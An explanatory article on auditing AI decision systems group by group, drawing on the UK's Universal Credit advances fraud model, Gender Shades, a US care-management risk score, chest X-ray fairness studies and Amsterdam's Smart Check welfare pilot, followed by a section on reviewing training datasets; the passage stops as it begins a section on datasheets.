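# Auditing AI outcomes group by group: data checks, recorded gaps and appeals

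## What it means to test a system group by group

Organisations use AI systems to help decide whom to interview for a job, whose benefit claim to investigate or which patients should get extra care. Such a system can work well for most people and badly for some. Testing it group by group means counting its results and errors separately for each group. A group is any sub-population of interest, such as women, people over 60 or Black women. A gap is a measured difference between groups in an outcome or an error rate. A gap is not necessarily unfair, and researchers have proposed conflicting criteria for judging whether it is.

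Group testing usually comes with three other practices. An organisation can check the data behind the system and how it was assembled. It can keep a gap record, a written entry that states each gap, how the organisation measured it, whom it affects, who is responsible and what they decided. It can also offer an appeal, so that a person who thinks a decision is wrong can ask for a review and, if they are right, a reversal. A bias audit is a planned check for gaps that ends in a written result, whether the system's owner or an outsider carries it out.

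A more direct remedy would be to adjust the model until the groups have equal outcomes. To judge whether that would be enough, we need to know what goes into a decision besides the model.

### One decision from data to outcome

Universal Credit is the UK's main benefit for people of working age. New claimants who cannot wait for their first payment can ask for an advance on it. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a machine-learning model to pick out requests that may be fraudulent. DWP's public record from December 2025, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, outlines the main stages of this process.

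The process starts with data about past requests. DWP took its target, the recorded quantity that a model learns to predict, from these data. DWP wants to detect fraud, but no database records fraud directly, so the target is based on how earlier requests turned out. If staff wrongly refused certain kinds of claimant, those refusals would be indistinguishable from detected frauds in the target.

The model is a classifier that links characteristics of a claim to the target and gives each new claim a score, in this case a probability of fraud. The system flags a claim when its score reaches a threshold. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) writes this rule as *R* ≥ τ, where *R* = *f*(*Z*) is the score the model *f* gives to inputs *Z*, and τ is the threshold. Lowering τ catches more fraud but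 also flags more honest people, so setting it is a policy choice.

Flagged requests go to a DWP employee, who reviews the available information and approves or declines them. The employee does not see the score or know that the model made the referral, and DWP mixes in control cases so that a referral does not in itself suggest guilt. The outcome is whether the advance is paid or refused. For flagged requests that the employee approves, the median delay in payment is one day.

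A data check comes at the beginning of this chain and examines the data and the target. Group testing can be applied to anything that can be counted, including scores, flags, the employee's decisions and payments. The gap record comes after the test and assigns its result to someone who has to make a decision about it. An appeal deals with the outcome for one person at a time. For advances, outsiders have more access to some of these four than to others. DWP publishes group results but withholds the description, quantity and representativeness of its data under the Freedom of Information Act, so nobody outside can repeat the data check. Appeals follow the ordinary route for payment decisions, with nothing specific to the model. A claimant whom the model flags and an employee then approves has been delayed but has no refusal to appeal against. Only a group test can show whether such delays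 fall mostly on one group.

### Four rates from one table

Suppose a fraud model of this kind scores 1,000 requests from each of two groups, and someone later determines whether each request was fraudulent. The numbers are invented.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent and flagged | 40 | 80 |
| Fraudulent and missed | 10 | 20 |
| Honest and flagged | 95 | 180 |
| Honest and not flagged | 855 | 720 |

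The base rate is the share of a group for whom the predicted outcome is true. It is 5% for group A (50 in 1,000) and 10% for group B. The selection rate is the share who get the favourable result, which here is payment without an extra check. It is 86.5% for group A (865 in 1,000) and 74% for group B (740 in 1,000).

The other two rates measure errors, and each has its own denominator. The false positive rate is the share of people flagged among those who should not be. It is 10% in group A (95 of 950) and 20% in group B (180 of 900). The false negative rate is the share of people missed among those who should be flagged, and it is 20% in both groups. The model therefore catches fraud equally well in both groups, but an honest member of group B is twice as likely to face an investigation.

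Organisations seldom have data for all four cells. They can't detect missed fraud unless somebody checks requests that the model passed, so DWP also sends a random sample of low-risk requests to its staff.

DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) reports the department's own group test for April 2024 to March 2025. The test uses two measures: how often the model flagged a group, and what share of those flags an employee confirmed by refusing the advance. The model flagged non-UK nationals 2.27 times as often as UK nationals. Employees confirmed about the same share of flags for both groups (a ratio of 0.97, too close to 1 to count as a difference). This second ratio compares the share of flags confirmed, not the false positive rates. In the invented table, the share of flags that prove right is also nearly equal, at 30% and 31%, although the false positive rate doubles. Likewise, if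 the model flags non-UK nationals more than twice as often and about the same share of flags is wrong in both groups, wrong flags per person scored are more than twice as common among non-UK nationals.

The evidence of a problem is stronger for claimants aged 55 to 65, because the model flagged them 2.80 times as often as people aged 35 to 44, but employees were only 0.58 times as likely to confirm the flag. DWP judged that there was minimal concern of discrimination and kept the model running, but decided to retrain it to reduce the age and nationality gaps. An internal test from February 2024 had already found statistically significant gaps in referrals and outcomes for every characteristic it covered, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*.

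Pfohl and colleagues show that when groups live in different circumstances, even the best possible predictor will generally perform differently across them, so a gap in performance doesn't prove that the model is badly built.

### What an average hides

A system might handle 10,000 people, 9,000 from a large group for which it is 97% accurate and 1,000 from a small group for which it is 77% accurate. It then makes 8,730 correct decisions for the large group and 770 for the small one, or 9,500 in all, so it is correct to report 95% accuracy overall. But the error rate is 23% for the small group and 3% for the large one, and the small group receives 230 of the 500 errors although it is only a tenth of the population.

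The average also gives a developer little reason to improve results for the small group. Bringing that group up to 97% would raise the overall figure by two points, but so would an improvement of a little over two points in the large group alone.

### Designing a disaggregated evaluation

Testing a system group by group is technically called disaggregated evaluation. In *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems*, Barocas, Guo and colleagues (2021) define this as assessing and reporting a system's performance separately for different groups of people. They avoid the word "audit" because in other industries an audit is an official examination with agreed roles that also covers procedures and documents. A disaggregated evaluation could be one part of such an audit.

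The result of a group-by-group test depends on several choices, starting with its purpose. An evaluator may want to establish that a gap exists or to find out what causes it. An exploratory evaluation looks for gaps worth following up, while a confirmatory one tests a stated hypothesis and has to account for everything else that could affect performance. Those other factors are hard enough to account for that Barocas and colleagues regard most well-known evaluations as exploratory.

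An audit can be run by outsiders or by the developer's own team. Outsiders are more credible, particularly when the findings are embarrassing, but they can usually only feed inputs into a system and observe the outputs. The developer's team knows how the parts fit together and can test before release, but it often doesn't publish the results.

Auditors can group people by social categories such as race and gender, or by observable properties such as skin tone. Social categories matter more in people's lives but are harder to assign without guesswork. The choice often depends on what data is available. For example, the UK Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) could test only one legally protected characteristic, age, because too few flagged claimants had answered its optional equality questions.

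An evaluator can reuse an existing dataset, scrape a new one from the web, take records from the system in use, or recruit people and collect new data from them. Reusing a dataset is cheap, but it may include very few people from the relevant groups, or only easy cases. For example, poor lighting harms face detection more for people with darker skin, so a test that used only well-lit photographs would miss that gap. Collecting new data solves most of these problems, but it is by far the most expensive option.

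The choice of metric also matters. If a face-recognition system controls an office door, a false positive harms the employer by letting a stranger in, and a false negative harms an employee by locking them out. A report on only one of these errors would miss any gap between groups in the other. A gap can also look small or large depending on whether it is stated as a difference or a ratio. Barocas and colleagues give the example of a system with a false negative rate of 0.01 for women and 0.1 for non-binary people, where the difference is only 0.09 but the ratio is ten to one.

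All of these choices depend on the evaluator knowing the right answers. If the recorded answers are wrong in ways nobody can identify, Barocas and colleagues consider the results meaningless, however careful the design. This concern applies directly to the advances figures, which count a referral as "correct" if an employee said no.

### Two tests that measure something else

Language models have made another kind of bias test common, the stereotype benchmark, which looks for harmful associations in the text a model produces. In a famous early case, a program built on word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers, completed the analogy "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker". This result shows an association between words but doesn't measure how any group of people fared.

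In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) surveyed 186 reports that developers issued with new models and 248 later sources. They put stereotypes and biased associations in one category and unequal performance across groups in another. They found that developers' own reporting on social impacts was sparse and often superficial, and that their reporting on bias was declining. Outside evaluators did broader and more rigorous work on both categories. An organisation that buys a model therefore cannot count on the model's documentation to include group results, and a good score on a stereotype benchmark would not replace them.

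A different test checks whether a system treats similar individuals alike. The usual method is to change a single attribute in one file, such as the applicant's name or nationality, and see whether the decision changes. A system can pass this test and still fail a group test. The UK's watchdog for the rights of EU citizens, IMA (2026), saw confidential material on the advances model and accepted that neither nationality nor anything similar is a risk factor in it. If that was already so in 2024–25, changing only the nationality on a request would not have changed its score. The model still flagged non-UK nationals 2.27 times as often, so in that case something else in their claims must have produced the gap. Conversely, two groups may have identical error rates while near-identical applicants within one of them get contradictory decisions.

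### Gender Shades and its follow-up

Reporting results by group is older than the current interest in AI. US regulators require it for clinical trials, and researchers were comparing face-recognition results by race, gender and age in the early 2000s. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), which tested commercial services that label a face as male or female, made the practice widely known in AI.

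They first examined two existing test sets and found that lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of one and 86.2% of the other. So they built their own from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They picked these countries for a good balance of men and women in parliament and a wide range of skin tones. A dermatologist determined each face's skin type on a six-point medical scale, which the researchers divided into lighter and darker halves. In April and May 2017 they ran the portraits through services from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. The table gives the percentage of each group's faces that the services labeled incorrectly.

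| | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 6.3 | 10.0 | 12.1 |
| Women | 10.7 | 21.3 | 20.3 |
| Darker-skinned people | 12.9 | 16.5 | 22.4 |
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8 | 34.5 | 34.7 |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

A company could have advertised 88% to 94% accuracy based on the first row. Splitting the results by gender or by skin type reveals a problem, but only splitting by both shows its full size. Darker-skinned women were 21.3% of the test set and accounted for well over half of each service's errors.

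To check whether the African portraits were just worse photographs, Buolamwini and Gebru looked at South Africa alone, where image quality was comparable to that of the European parliaments and members had a wide range of skin types. The same pattern appeared, and all of Microsoft's errors there involved darker-skinned women. Photo quality is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap, but this does not isolate skin tone as the cause, since facial shape, hairstyle or age may also differ between the groups. The study also covered only gender labelling. Matching a face to an identity, as police face search does, is a separate task that needs its own test.

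Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018 to find out whether publicly naming the companies had made a difference. All three had released new versions within seven months of the original audit. Their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points, and their overall error rates had fallen by 5.72 to 8.3 points. Two companies that the first study had not named, Amazon and Kairos, mislabelled 31.37% and 22.50% of darker-skinned women, roughly the same as the three named companies a year earlier. The publicity probably explains some of the difference, but the first study had not tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so we can't tell from these figures how fast either was improving without it.

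## Why correcting only the model is considered insufficient

When a group test finds a gap, the developer can try to remove it with a model-level fix, which changes the training weights, the training objective or the model's outputs to equalise a measured quantity between groups.

Developers can reweight the data, so that some past cases count for more in training and others for less. They can add a penalty for gaps between groups to the quantity that the training process minimises. Or they can adjust the trained model's outputs, for example by giving each group its own threshold. In the invented fraud table above, the model flagged 10% of honest people in group A and 20% in group B. Adjusting the outputs would mean raising group B's threshold until the model flagged only 90 of the group's 900 honest members. The model would then miss some of the fraud in group B that it used to catch.

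### The argument

Critics of model-level fixes mostly accept that a fix can shrink a gap. They deny that an organisation can stop there. Their argument has three premises:

1. A fix equalises only the quantity that somebody measured, for the groups that somebody named, on the data they had.
2. Some gaps arise outside the model, in the choice of target, in the threshold, in the way staff use the output or in the institution's own policy.
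3. A gap that a fix closed on old data may reopen when the organisation uses the model on new people.

If all three claims are true, a corrected model can still be part of an unfair process, and the organisation won't find out unless it also checks the rest of that process.

It is close to true by definition that a fix equalises only what somebody measured, since a training process can use only the numbers it is given. The claims that gaps also arise outside the model and that corrected gaps reopen are empirical. If gaps rarely arose outside the model and fixes usually lasted, correcting the model would be enough in most cases, and the other practices would hardly be worth the effort.

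### Equal results can be worse results

A fix that equalises a rate between groups can do so at any level. Suppose a screening system finds 90 of every 100 cancers in group A and 70 of every 100 in group B. A developer could equalise the rates at 90, 80 or 70 in both groups. At 70, the system misses 20 more cancers per 100 in group A than before, without finding any more in group B.

In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) object to levelling down, which means imposing losses that do nothing to help the worse-off group. Their objection does not cover cases where one group's gain requires another's loss, as when a company with ten places to fill can hire more women only by hiring fewer men.

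The usual methods are prone to levelling down because they equalise groups with the smallest possible loss of accuracy, and missing more cases of a rare condition lowers accuracy very little. If group A has 10,000 people and 100 cancers, missing 20 more of them lowers its accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points. Mittelstadt and colleagues point out that a model that never predicts cancer is more than 99% accurate when fewer than 1% of people have it. Finding the missing cases in group B might require better images or more data from that group, and adjusting the existing model can't supply either.

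One could defend levelling down by arguing that equality has value in itself, even when it helps nobody. Mittelstadt and colleagues examine the philosophical and legal versions of this defence and conclude that it will rarely succeed, partly because developers don't do the measurement and analysis needed to support it. They propose a minimum rate for every group instead. With a floor of 85%, the screening system could keep finding 90 cancers in group A but would have to find more in group B, probably with more false alarms. Since a floor is also a constraint that a developer puts on the model, their objection counts against equality as a training goal but is no reason to leave a bad model as it is.

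### Predicting cost instead of need

The best evidence that a gap can come from the target is a study of care-management programmes in the United States, which give patients with complex needs extra nursing and appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use risk scores to decide who gets one. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used commercial score of this type, using the scores and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients scoring above the 97th percentile for the programme and referred those above the 55th to their doctors for consideration.

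The algorithm did not use race. It predicted each patient's total health-care cost in the following year, and did so about equally well for Black and White patients. At the median score, care cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. But Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, they had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. The scores missed this difference because care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than care for White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that the cost difference comes from barriers to getting care and from how the health system treats Black patients. A model that predicted cost accurately was therefore bound to underestimate Black patients' need.

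Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a selection without the health gap between Black and White patients. They replaced healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients on either side were equally ill. The Black share of those automatically selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) attributes this rise to replacing cost with a closer measure of need, but no retrained model produced it. When Obermeyer and colleagues trained new models on the hospital's data, the Black share of the highest-risk group was 14.1% with total cost as the target, 21.0% with avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays) and 26.7% with the number of chronic conditions that flared up. Predicting flare-ups instead of total cost nearly doubled the share, which is a large effect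 but much smaller than the simulated one.

A model-level fix could have missed the problem here. Black patients were 11.9% of the sample and 17.7% of those automatically selected, so the algorithm already selected them at a higher rate than White patients. A developer who equalised selection rates would have cut their share to about 12%, while one who checked whether scores predicted cost equally well for both groups would have found almost nothing to correct. Either could have reported success. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* similarly attributes the problem mainly to a mismatch between target and proxy, not to model bias in the usual sense. Comparing error rates against patients' actual health could have revealed the gap, but a developer with the health data to do that could have used it as the target in the first place.

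An engineer could reasonably argue that changing the target is itself a model-level fix. The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. It then worked with the researchers on a version that kept the same sample, inputs and training process and changed only the target, to an index that combined health with cost. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%.

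Changing what the model predicts is not a model-level fix under the definition used here, because nobody adjusted the model to equalise a quantity between groups. Someone could still count it as one, and it worked very well, but the developer would have needed a way to know which change to make. The choice depended on knowing that spending understates the needs of Black patients. That fact came from medical records and knowledge of the health system, and could not be seen from the model's own training target.

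Finding such a fault may not take much data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* tested a tool called AEquity on the same case. With a race-balanced sample of 1,024 patients (3% of the available data), the tool could identify which of the three targets would be least biased.

### The judge, the doctor and the institution

Even with a good target, a model's output is usually only one step towards a decision. In the United States, for example, judges use risk scores to help decide whether to release a defendant before trial. Suppose a tool recommends detention for 200 of 1,000 defendants in each of two groups, so its recommendations show no gap. If judges follow every recommendation for group B but only half of those for group A, they will detain 20% of group B and 10% of group A.

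Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) argue in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* that fairness belongs to a whole system, such as hiring or criminal justice, and not to one tool within it. Computer scientists routinely describe a component by its inputs and outputs and ignore everything around it, a practice they call abstraction. It works well for properties such as speed or accuracy but, they argue, fails for fairness. With pretrial risk scores, for example, a developer can guarantee that a score keeps the racial gap within a fixed limit, but the guarantee holds only if judges act on the score. Some judges ignore it, some rely on it too heavily and some depart from it more often for one group than another.

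They also criticize the habit of writing fairness methods as reusable software. Their examples cover all three kinds of model-level fix: methods that edit training data, methods that add a fairness term to the training objective, and a "wrapper" that can adjust the outputs of any classifier. Every such method rests on assumptions, for example that the recorded data are close to the facts, or that the groups are really alike in whatever the model predicts. These assumptions can hold in one court district but not in the next.

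An engineer could also measure the judges' decisions and adjust the tool until the detention rates are equal. This is close to what Selbst and colleagues recommend, since they want to treat the people who use a tool as part of the system. But the adjusted tool then depends on how particular judges behave, so the developer has to repeat the work for every court.

A fix based on rates would still miss some of what people mean by fairness. Under US law, an employer may be free to dismiss a worker for one reason but break the law by dismissing the same worker because of race. The outcome is the same in both cases, so counting outcomes cannot distinguish them.

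The care-management study shows how little a human reviewer may change. Doctors decided whether to enrol the patients the hospital referred to them, and 19.2% of those enrolled were Black. Picking patients at random among those with the same scores would have given 18.3%, which is not a statistically significant difference. Picking those with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score would have given 26.9%. The doctors left most of the existing gap in place, though they did not add one of their own, as the judges do in the invented example.

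Setting the threshold is a policy decision about how many honest people an organisation is willing to investigate. If the organisation in the invented fraud example raised its threshold until both false positive rates had halved, to 5% and 10%, it would investigate half as many honest people, but the ratio between the groups would stay the same. That number can matter more to the people affected than the ratio does.

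Ragnedda and Ruiu extend the argument to the institution, since a statistically balanced system can still serve a punitive welfare policy. That is true, but it is a point about which policies are right, and people can disagree about that even when they agree about every measurement. There is also less evidence on how gaps arise inside organisations than on targets. *Applied and Filtered (2026)*, an audit based on five years of real decisions in a public employment system, notes that few independent evaluations exist of public-sector systems in use.

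### Debiased models at new hospitals

Medical imaging provides a cleaner test of whether fixes last, because researchers can run one model on images from many hospitals. *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications (2024)* describes a general hospital that adopts a system from a children's hospital. The general hospital also treats adults, so a system that was fair to the children may not be fair to everyone there. The hospital may have trouble checking this, because it would need expensive expert diagnoses to test against.

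*The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports a large test of this problem. A model trained on chest X-rays can pick up a patient's age, sex and race from the image and use them as shortcuts, predicting disease from those traits instead of from signs of illness. The researchers trained 3,456 models on X-rays from Boston. Some had no fix, and others had one of several, including reweighting and methods that remove information about the patient's group from the model's internal representation. The researchers then tested the models on five other X-ray collections, from California, Maryland, Spain and Vietnam.

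On Boston data, ordinary models for detecting an enlarged heart had false negative rates that differed by about 20 percentage points between patients over 80 and patients aged 18 to 40. Several of the fixes closed this gap while keeping overall performance similar. But among models that predicted whether an X-ray was free of disease, those with smaller gaps in error rates tended to have larger gaps in calibration, which is how well predicted probabilities match actual frequencies. The section on when a gap counts as unfair covers such conflicts between fairness criteria.

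Yang and colleagues then tested whether the models with the smallest gaps in Boston also had the smallest gaps elsewhere, using 16 combinations of a diagnosis and a patient characteristic. In five, the correlation was negative, meaning that models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair at the other sites. In three more, it was positive but weak. The correlation was nearly perfect (0.98) for fluid around the lungs with patients grouped by age, but −0.50 for a collapsed lung with patients grouped by sex and race together. Overall accuracy carried over reliably in every case, so a hospital that checked only accuracy would not have detected these differences in fairness.

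In the same study, an ordinary model trained in California developed a gap between women and men when it was tested on the Boston images. The model was trained to recognise X-rays without disease, and in California it wrongly cleared sick women and sick men at practically the same rate. In Boston, its error rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and by 0.8 for men.

Correcting the model can still reduce gaps at outside sites. A method called DANN, which trains a model so that a second network cannot tell a patient's group from the model's internal representation, produced the smallest gaps on average across 42 outside tests. It did significantly better than no fix. Yang and colleagues also found that choosing the model that encodes the least information about group membership leads to fairer results at unknown sites than choosing the one with the smallest gap on its home data. These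 findings support choosing the fix carefully and testing again at each site. When Yang and colleagues wrote, the US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, did not require testing on outside data.

A systematic review, *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, found that models lost up to 24% of their specificity, the share of healthy people they correctly identify as healthy, when tested on external data. The review covers overall performance, so it confirms that performance often changes when models are used in new settings, but not whether the loss is greater for some groups.

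### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried harder than most organisations to correct a model before relying on it. When a resident applies for welfare, a caseworker decides whether to refer the application to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon the applicant and visit the home unannounced. In more than half of cases, the investigators find nothing wrong. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model to take over this first screening. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the city wanted fewer investigations and a higher share of justified ones, and projected savings of €2.4 million a year.

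Smart Check was trained on 3,400 past investigations and used 15 variables, including an applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies for them, such as postcodes. Any application with a score above 0.56 would go to investigators.

The fullest technical account is Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. The investigative newsroom obtained the code and had the city run tests on the applicants' data, because privacy law prevented the city from sharing it. The article describes two weaknesses in the training data. More than half of the past cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice. The label also depended on subjective judgement.

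The city then chose to measure the gap in the false positive share, which is the number of people wrongly flagged divided by everyone in the group. (The false positive rate divides the same number by only those who should not be flagged.) The city reasoned that equalizing this share across groups would spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. The table gives four measures for the first version of the model.

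| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants (the city's measure) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those who should not be flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on the first three measures and better on the fourth. The city's measure shows the smallest gap of those three, with a ratio of 1.3 compared with 1.7 for the false positive rate.

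The city first tried the model, Smart Check, on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts reinvestigated the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. By the city's measure, the model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city ran the same test on its caseworkers, which few organisations do, and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

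The team responded by reweighting the data. Among past cases labelled worthy of investigation, it gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one, and it did the reverse among the remaining cases. In tests, Dutch and non-Dutch applicants now had nearly the same false positive share. The model was also 20% more accurate than the caseworkers in internal tests.

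The fix equalised one measure for one kind of group. The city did not try to correct other gaps, such as the one between men and women. Lighthouse Reports found that full-time parents, who were already more likely than other people to be wrongly flagged, fared even worse by comparison after the reweighting. The city hadn't noticed because it had not looked at whether applicants had children. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned that even if the model became fairer to migrants as a whole, it could still discriminate against migrant women, or against migrant women in certain postcodes. Gaps have also remained in some debiased hiring models (see the section on what an audit should cover).

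In 2023 the city used Smart Check on nearly 1,600 real applications. It was supposed to flag fewer people than the caseworkers had, but it flagged more, and it was no better at finding applications that deserved investigation. The bias also returned in the opposite direction, with women now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones.

Accounts of the pilot disagree about whether people also reviewed the applications, which affects how to interpret it. Lighthouse Reports dates the pilot from June to August and writes that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so nobody could compare the two on the same applications. The Pulitzer Center says a human reviewed each application alongside the model. According to the city's entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, the pilot ran from April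 to July and an enforcement employee checked the model's labels.

Nobody has fully explained the reversal. Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold was too low, which would explain the excess flags and which the city could easily have corrected, but it finds the reversed bias harder to explain. Chance may have played a part, because the numbers were small. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and Smart Check wrongly flagged 11% of the women and 9% of the men, women would be 22% more likely to be wrongly flagged. But a difference of this size in either direction would occur almost one time in five even if the true rates were equal. The pilot is therefore better evidence that the city could not rely on its fix than that the fix caused the opposite bias.

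Rutger Groot Wassink, who was responsible for social affairs in the city government, stopped the pilot in late November 2023. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for a contract with the consulting firm Deloitte.

The public Algorithm Register entry for Smart Check is out of date. It marks the system as out of use, with an end date of September 2023, but still describes the pilot as under way, even though the city last changed the entry in September 2025. It also still lists as advantages that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics and judges applications better than staff do. Both claims date from before the pilot, and the entry includes no pilot results.

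### Going back to the caseworkers

When Amsterdam abandoned Smart Check, it returned to caseworkers whom its own test had found biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, told the reporters that this was "a bit like no decision". Jiahao Chen, an AI ethics consultant, asked why people hold AI systems to a higher standard than human staff, given that nobody had tried to correct the caseworkers' bias systematically. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but has postponed it several times. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, would have liked about another year to test and improve the model.

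Where a developer knows what is wrong and can measure it, changing the software may well be the quickest remedy. Amsterdam could run Smart Check on a year of old applications, find a gap, change the weights and run it again, all before the model affected anyone. It had no comparable way to retrain its caseworkers and check the result on the same files. In the care-management case, a new prediction target removed most of the bias that doctors had left in place. The companies named in the Gender Shades audit also reduced their largest gaps within months by releasing new software versions. An organisation that refused to make such fixes because they are "insufficient" would leave people worse off for no reason.

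But the comparison with caseworkers favours the model only if the model is less biased or more accurate, and the pilot gave Amsterdam no grounds to think it was. De Koning himself said the city could not state definitely that Smart Check was not discriminating. The city knew this only because it had measured the results again on live applications.

The strongest critics would have rejected even a perfectly balanced model. The Participation Council, a 15-member committee that includes benefit recipients and their advocates, persuaded the city to drop age and several other variables. Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024) credits the council with valuable input on the design, but in March 2022 the council had called on the city to end the experiment. It argued that scoring every applicant was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Anke van der Vliet,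 a longtime member, agreed that the caseworkers discriminated too, and said the council had always maintained this. She and other advocates wanted the city to address the distrust that recipients face and benefits that lag behind the cost of living. De Zwart asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but never apply for it.

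## Examining how the dataset was assembled

Before training Smart Check, Amsterdam could have noticed that the training data had an inflated share of suspicious cases and a subjective label. A dataset review looks for such weaknesses by examining where an organisation's records came from and what happened to them before they reached the model.

### Six questions for a reviewer

A reviewer can ask six questions, roughly in the order in which the data came into being:

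1. Where did the records come from?
2. Who could not appear in them?
3. How did somebody sample and filter them?
4. Who labelled them, and by what rule?
5. What is missing?
6. How does the mix of people compare with the people the system will meet?

It is tempting to start with the mix, because counting is easy. But the count means little until the reviewer knows how people got into the dataset. Smart Check's records came from investigations, and an application normally reached the investigators only if a caseworker had referred it. Applicants whom no caseworker suspected had little chance of appearing, so the model learned almost nothing about how ordinary applications turn out, although it later had to score everyone. (Selection of this kind can also mislead a group test, as the section on when a gap counts as unfair explains.)

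A dataset can be missing details about people as well as the people themselves. If ethnicity is blank in most records, nobody can compare the dataset's ethnic mix with the population's. Categories such as "other" or "mixed" can also hide a group, as can tables that list age and gender separately but never together.

### Four faults in the records of a group

A review can uncover four different faults, and collecting more records from the same source cures only one of them.

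The simplest flaw in a dataset is having too few records of a group. Alderman, Palmer and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, mention an algorithm for detecting acute kidney injury that worked less well for women because of the sex imbalance in its training data. The obvious remedy would be more records of women.

A dataset can also have many records of a group but draw them all from an unrepresentative part of it. Hospital data covers only people who reached a hospital. If members of one group have trouble seeing a doctor and come in only when they are very ill, the hospital's records will make the whole group look sicker than it is and will contain little information about early symptoms for a model to learn from. Another year of records from the same hospital would have the same problem. The developer would need data from another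 source, such as a screening programme or community clinics.

Labels can be less accurate for one group than for another. Suppose 100 people in each of two groups have a disease, and doctors diagnosed 90 of them in group A but 70 in group B. A model that reproduces the doctors' diagnoses perfectly will miss 10% of the sick people in group A and 30% in group B. If the model is tested against those same diagnoses, its measured miss rate will be zero in both groups. The remedy is to have someone check at least a sample of the labels against better evidence. A wrong target, such as cost in the care-management study, is a separate problem, because it can occur even when the recorded figures are accurate.

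Finally, data cleaning may remove a group. Alderman and colleagues give the example of curators dropping patients who do not fit a male or female category. The original records were fine in this case, so the remedy is to change the cleaning rule and restore those patients to the dataset.

### A group with 20% of patients and 4% of records

Suppose a hospital has 10,000 records with which to build and test a model that detects a disease. Group B makes up 20% of its patients but only 400 of the records, or 4%. The developer is choosing between two versions of the model, with these error rates (the numbers are invented):

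| | Group A | Group B | Average over the records | Average over actual patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 5% | 20% | 5.6% | 8.0% |
| Version 2 | 6% | 12% | 6.2% | 7.2% |

Training usually minimises average error, with every record counted equally. It would therefore select version 1, even though version 2 makes fewer mistakes on the people who actually come to the hospital. It would select version 2 only if group B supplied more than a ninth of the records.

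The test data has the same fault as the training data. Developers commonly hold back some records for testing. If this developer sets aside 2,000 at random, about 80 will be from group B, and Version 1 will have an error rate of about 5.6% on the test but 8% on real patients. Reporting the groups separately solves this part of the problem, because group B's error rate doesn't depend on how many people from group A are in the test. But group B's results then rest on very few people. If one patient in ten has the disease, the test includes about eight sick people from group B, and one more missed diagnosis raises the group's false negative rate by 12.5 percentage points.

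The developer could count each record from group B six times as heavily as one from group A, which would bring the group's weight back up to 20%. Training would then favour version 2. The correction is useful but adds no patients, so everything the model learns about the disease in group B still comes from about 32 sick people. If those 32 are unusual, the extra weight makes the model depend on them more.

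### Datasheets and data statements

Many of the six questions are hard to answer years later, when the people who collected the data have moved on. Under several proposals, they would therefore write down the answers while collecting the data.

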